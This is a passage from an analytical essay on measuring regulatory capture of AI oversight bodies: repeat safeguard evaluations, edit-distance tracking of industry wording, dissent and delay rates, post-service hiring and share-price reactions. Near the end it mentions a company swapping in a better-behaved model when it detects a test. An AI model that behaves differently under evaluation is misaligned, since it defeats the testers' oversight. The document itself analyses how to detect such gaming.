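The body found 34 of the 40 safeguards on one model adequate (85%) and the second team found 26 adequate (65%), a gap of 20 points. They disagreed about ten safeguards, and the body's view favoured the company in nine of them. If neither team leaned either way, each disagreement would be as likely to favour the company as not, and the chance that at least nine of ten would favour it is 11/1,024, or about 1%. Doubling this figure to allow for a gap in the other direction gives about 2%, which is still below the 5% threshold and is clearer evidence than the 120 votes gave.

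The calculation holds only if the safeguards are separate. One trick might defeat all nine safeguards that the body wrongly approved. If those nine had only three distinct weaknesses between them, three of four disagreements would favour the company, which would happen by chance 31% of the time. The teams should therefore agree which safeguards count as separate before either team begins.

A real gap may also arise because the second team was more skilled, had more time or used a newer method of attack, and so found flaws that an honest first team missed. Repeat evaluations for several companies help to separate weak testing from favouritism. If the body is 20 points too generous to the company its members have ties to and 18 points too generous to a competitor, its tests are poor but it shows little sign of favouring either company. Gaps of 20 and 2 points would be much harder to explain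 without favouritism, although an analyst would need enough tests at both companies to rule out chance. Repeat evaluations can't reveal an error that both teams make, for instance because they use the same flawed benchmark.

A simpler version repeats only the judgement, not the tests. Officials remove the company's name from the test records and give them to other experts, who write their own verdict. This requires no further access to the model. It works for questions such as whether a safeguard is "adequate", where Moore and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can sincerely believe their own biased judgements. But it won't reveal tests that the first team should have run but didn't, and some experts will recognise the model from its answers.

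The Commission could organise repeat evaluations using its existing panel. Its regulation allows it to appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf, so it could appoint two teams and keep each team's results from the other until both had finished. A large gap between the results would still meet only the second of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. To show that a company caused the gap, an investigator would need contracts, messages or records of meetings.

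### Borrowed wording

Bodies that write standards or advice make few decisions but produce a lot of text, so the signal is the share of companies' proposed changes that appear in the final version minus the share for everyone else. An analyst needs the first draft, every submission and the final text. If companies propose 50 changes and the body adopts 20, while universities and civil society groups propose 50 and it adopts 10, the gap is 20 points and *z* is about 2.2. One long document could therefore yield a statistically significant result, but related changes often succeed or fail together, which makes the evidence weaker than it would be if the changes were independent.

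Software can do much of the searching. It calculates the minimum edit distance between two texts, which is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Changing "must" to "should" in "developers must test every model" counts as one edit. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) applies such a method to EU laws on which the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers, which represents national governments, disagreed. For each of 20 laws, it compares Parliament's version, the Council's version and the final compromise, and checks the results against amendments that other researchers had counted by hand. An AI standard would need the same three-way comparison between the oversight body's draft, a company's proposal and the final text.

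Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a change matters, because replacing "must" with "should" can remove an obligation, while a page of copied definitions may be harmless. People who don't know who proposed each change should therefore rate whether it weakens the text. A change that weakens the text may still have an innocent explanation, such as the company pointing out a test that doesn't work. Identical wording may also come from an older standard that both sides copied.

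In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government documents about AI, such as proposed rules and requests for information. Businesses cited less than most other organisations. At equal length, a university's comment contained 2.4 times as many citations as a company's. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone by supplying more technical information. However, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

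These figures describe what commenters supplied, and an agency may ignore most of it. They also exclude private meetings, where a company may have more influence. Counting how often an agency mentions a comment isn't enough either. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of such mentions came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. So an analyst should look for a company's influence in the rule itself.

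### Dissent and delay

The dissent rate is the number of dissenting votes divided by all votes. The best comparison is with the same body's earlier rate on similar questions, since bodies differ widely in how they settle arguments. A low rate may mean only that the evidence was clear, but a sharp fall after new appointments deserves more attention, particularly if the new members share a funder.

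Bodies that decide by consensus would score zero on this measure whatever their members thought. They could ask each member to write a short private verdict before the discussion, then compare these verdicts with the final text. If six of ten members privately thought a model unsafe and the body then unanimously called it safe, somebody should find out what changed their minds, though it may have been a good argument. The EU panel may also vote by a silence procedure, in which a member who doesn't object counts as agreeing. That would make the measure less reliable, because a silent member may agree or may not have read the email.

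Delay is the median number of days the body takes to publish a completed unfavourable finding, minus the median for favourable ones. A similar measure compares the shares of unfavourable and favourable findings that the body never publishes. Unfavourable findings can legitimately take longer to publish, since a company may need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. The body can allow for this by setting a limit in advance, such as 90 days, and counting the findings that exceed it.

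An observer measuring how long the AI Office takes to handle an alert from the EU panel should count from the day the panel first sent it. The office's two-week deadline runs from receipt of a complete alert, and if the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. An alert could therefore remain open for months without the office missing its deadline.

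### Careers and share prices

The exit rate is the share of former members who took paid work with a regulated company within 24 months of leaving, counting only those who left at least 24 months ago. More recent leavers are excluded because they still have time to move. Suppose ten people have left, six of them more than two years ago, and three of those six joined a regulated company within 24 months. The rate is 50%, whereas dividing by all ten would give 30%. The right benchmark is the rate at which similar specialists who never served on the body moved to these companies over the same period, because both rates may be high in a field with few employers.

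A measure of leniency before exit comes closer to showing a shift in decisions. It is the gap between how a member treats their future employer and how they treat other companies, minus the same gap for colleagues who stayed. If a tester who later joins a company approved 80% of its safeguards and 65% of other companies', the gap is 15 points. If colleagues approved 70% and 63%, their gap is seven points, which suggests that the company's safeguards were somewhat better. The remaining eight points are the signal, though they might still reflect chance or sincere admiration for the company's work. The patent office had a million applications to analyse, whereas an AI institute may have two or three leavers, so several institutes would probably have to combine their records.

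If investors expect a new member of an oversight body to be lenient toward a company, the company's shares should rise when they learn of the appointment. Analysts can test this by calculating the abnormal return, which is the company's return that day minus the return predicted from the market's movement. Suppose the shares rise 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, and they usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. The abnormal return is 1.8%. If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%, a rise of this size is very weak evidence that investors expect leniency.

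With the same standard deviation, the method has an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a single appointment only if that effect is at least about 5.6% of the company's value. No seat on an advisory panel is likely to be worth that much to Google or Microsoft. Averaging 25 appointments announced on separate days would lower the threshold to about 1.1%, but the EU announced all 60 members of its panel at once. The method also doesn't work for companies that aren't publicly traded.

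A clear rise would also be ambiguous, because investors may welcome a competent member who makes decisions more predictable. If all the frontier companies gained, investors might be expecting weaker rules. A gain for one company and losses for its competitors would fit the concern about exclusive ties or rules that shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed".

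### False alarms and gaming

An observer who tests enough signals will find something suspicious. If 12 independent signals each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%, even at an unbiased body. It would be better to choose one main signal in advance, preferably the gap in repeat evaluations, and treat the others as reasons to investigate.

Missed cases are a bigger problem for small bodies. If 20 of 100 panels had the 15-point bias in the voting example and the other 80 had none, a test with 60 independent votes per group would flag about eight of the biased panels and two of the unbiased ones as favouring the company. Most of the flagged panels would be biased, but the test would miss about 12 other biased panels.

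In his ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests that agencies might take more care if someone regularly scored their decisions on an agreed capture "index". Publishing each measure separately would be safer, because a single score could hide a serious failing if a low exit rate offset a large gap in repeat evaluations. Carpenter also asks who would do the scoring. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, have the right investigative tools but are already busy. Universities increasingly depend on government and corporate money, so they may not be neutral.

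People who understand a measure can also try to defeat it. To reduce the tied share, a company could end a member's consulting contract before the appointment and renew it after the term. The EU form would reveal the old contract, since it covers the past five years, but not a private promise to renew it. A funder could make funding look less concentrated by passing its money through several foundations. Members who want to choose their successors could ask an outsider to nominate the people they prefer. Two bodies could avoid an overlap by appointing two close colleagues instead of the same person.

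Oversight bodies and their members can also manipulate measures of their conduct. Members with ties to the company could vote against it whenever the result was already certain, which would shrink the voting gap without changing any outcome, so analysts should examine close votes separately. One member could dissent on minor points to keep the dissent rate from looking too low. An institute could hide a bad result by leaving the evaluation unfinished, so that there would be no completed finding whose publication delay could be measured. It should therefore record when each evaluation begins.

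A company could have a trade association or a friendly academic submit its wording, or could paraphrase it so that software finds no match. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did, and suggest that the two groups divide the work. This is not improper, but an analyst who counted only companies' own submissions would miss part of the industry's influence.

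A company could stay out of the exit rate by waiting until the 25th month to hire an official, or by paying them through a law firm. It could also hire a few strict officials to make its recruitment look innocent, which would weaken the measure of leniency before exit. A government could let the names of new members leak gradually, so that share prices never moved much on any one day.

Repeat evaluation is harder to game because the body doesn't control the second result. The company could still influence that result by supplying a better-behaved version of the model, if it can tell that a test is under way. It could also give the second team less time or access so that the team finds fewer flaws. If the company chooses or pays that team, the original conflict of interest returns. An independent official should pick the evaluations to repeat at random, after the first results are final, and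 confirm that both teams had the same version of the model and the same access.

### What to record from the first day

A body can't easily reconstruct these data later, because officials forget who suggested a candidate and companies replace the models that the body tested. The 24-month period for measuring exits would end in 2030 for EU panel members who serve one full term from June 2026, but the European Commission plans to stop holding their forms two years before that.

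An oversight body can record each member's votes without publishing them immediately. If every vote appeared at once under a member's name, a company could see which members to reward with a job offer, and a member who hoped for one could prove their loyalty. The Commission could likewise see which members to reward with another term. The body could instead give the named votes to an independent auditor and publish separate yearly totals for members with and without ties, as long as each group was large enough to hide individual votes.

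The regulation requires the EU panel's secretariat to publish members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, the panel's opinions (except for confidential parts), and the participants and conclusions of its hearings. An outsider can use these records to measure overlap with other bodies and count declared ties, but can calculate almost none of the measures of conduct.

| What to record | Signals it allows | What the EU panel's public records allow |
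|---|---|---|
| Every applicant and their ties when they applied | Excess of tied members | A count of members' declared ties; no comparison, because the rules don't require a list of applicants |
| Amount and source of each member's funding | Concentration of funding | A count of members per declared funder; no amounts required |
| Members' employers and other appointments | Overlap with other bodies | Yes, from names, CVs and declarations |
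| Who proposed each candidate, formally or informally | Nomination by members | Only the formal rule and the nominations for chair and vice-chair |
| Each member's vote, private verdict and recusals | Votes by tie; dissent rate | No; the rules don't require publication of votes or dissents |
| Model version, test materials and full results | Gap in blind repeat evaluations | No |
| Every draft, outside submission and meeting with a company | Industry wording; evidence of who caused a shift | Partly, from final opinions and hearings; no drafts required |
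| Dates on which each finding was started, finished, sent and published | Findings delayed or withheld | Publication dates of opinions only; the rules don't mention publishing alerts |
| Members' jobs for 24 months after they leave | Exit rate | Only if outsiders follow members' careers themselves |
| Who made each decision about which company | Leniency before exit | No |
| Exact time of each appointment's announcement | Share-price reaction | The date, but all 60 appointments share it |
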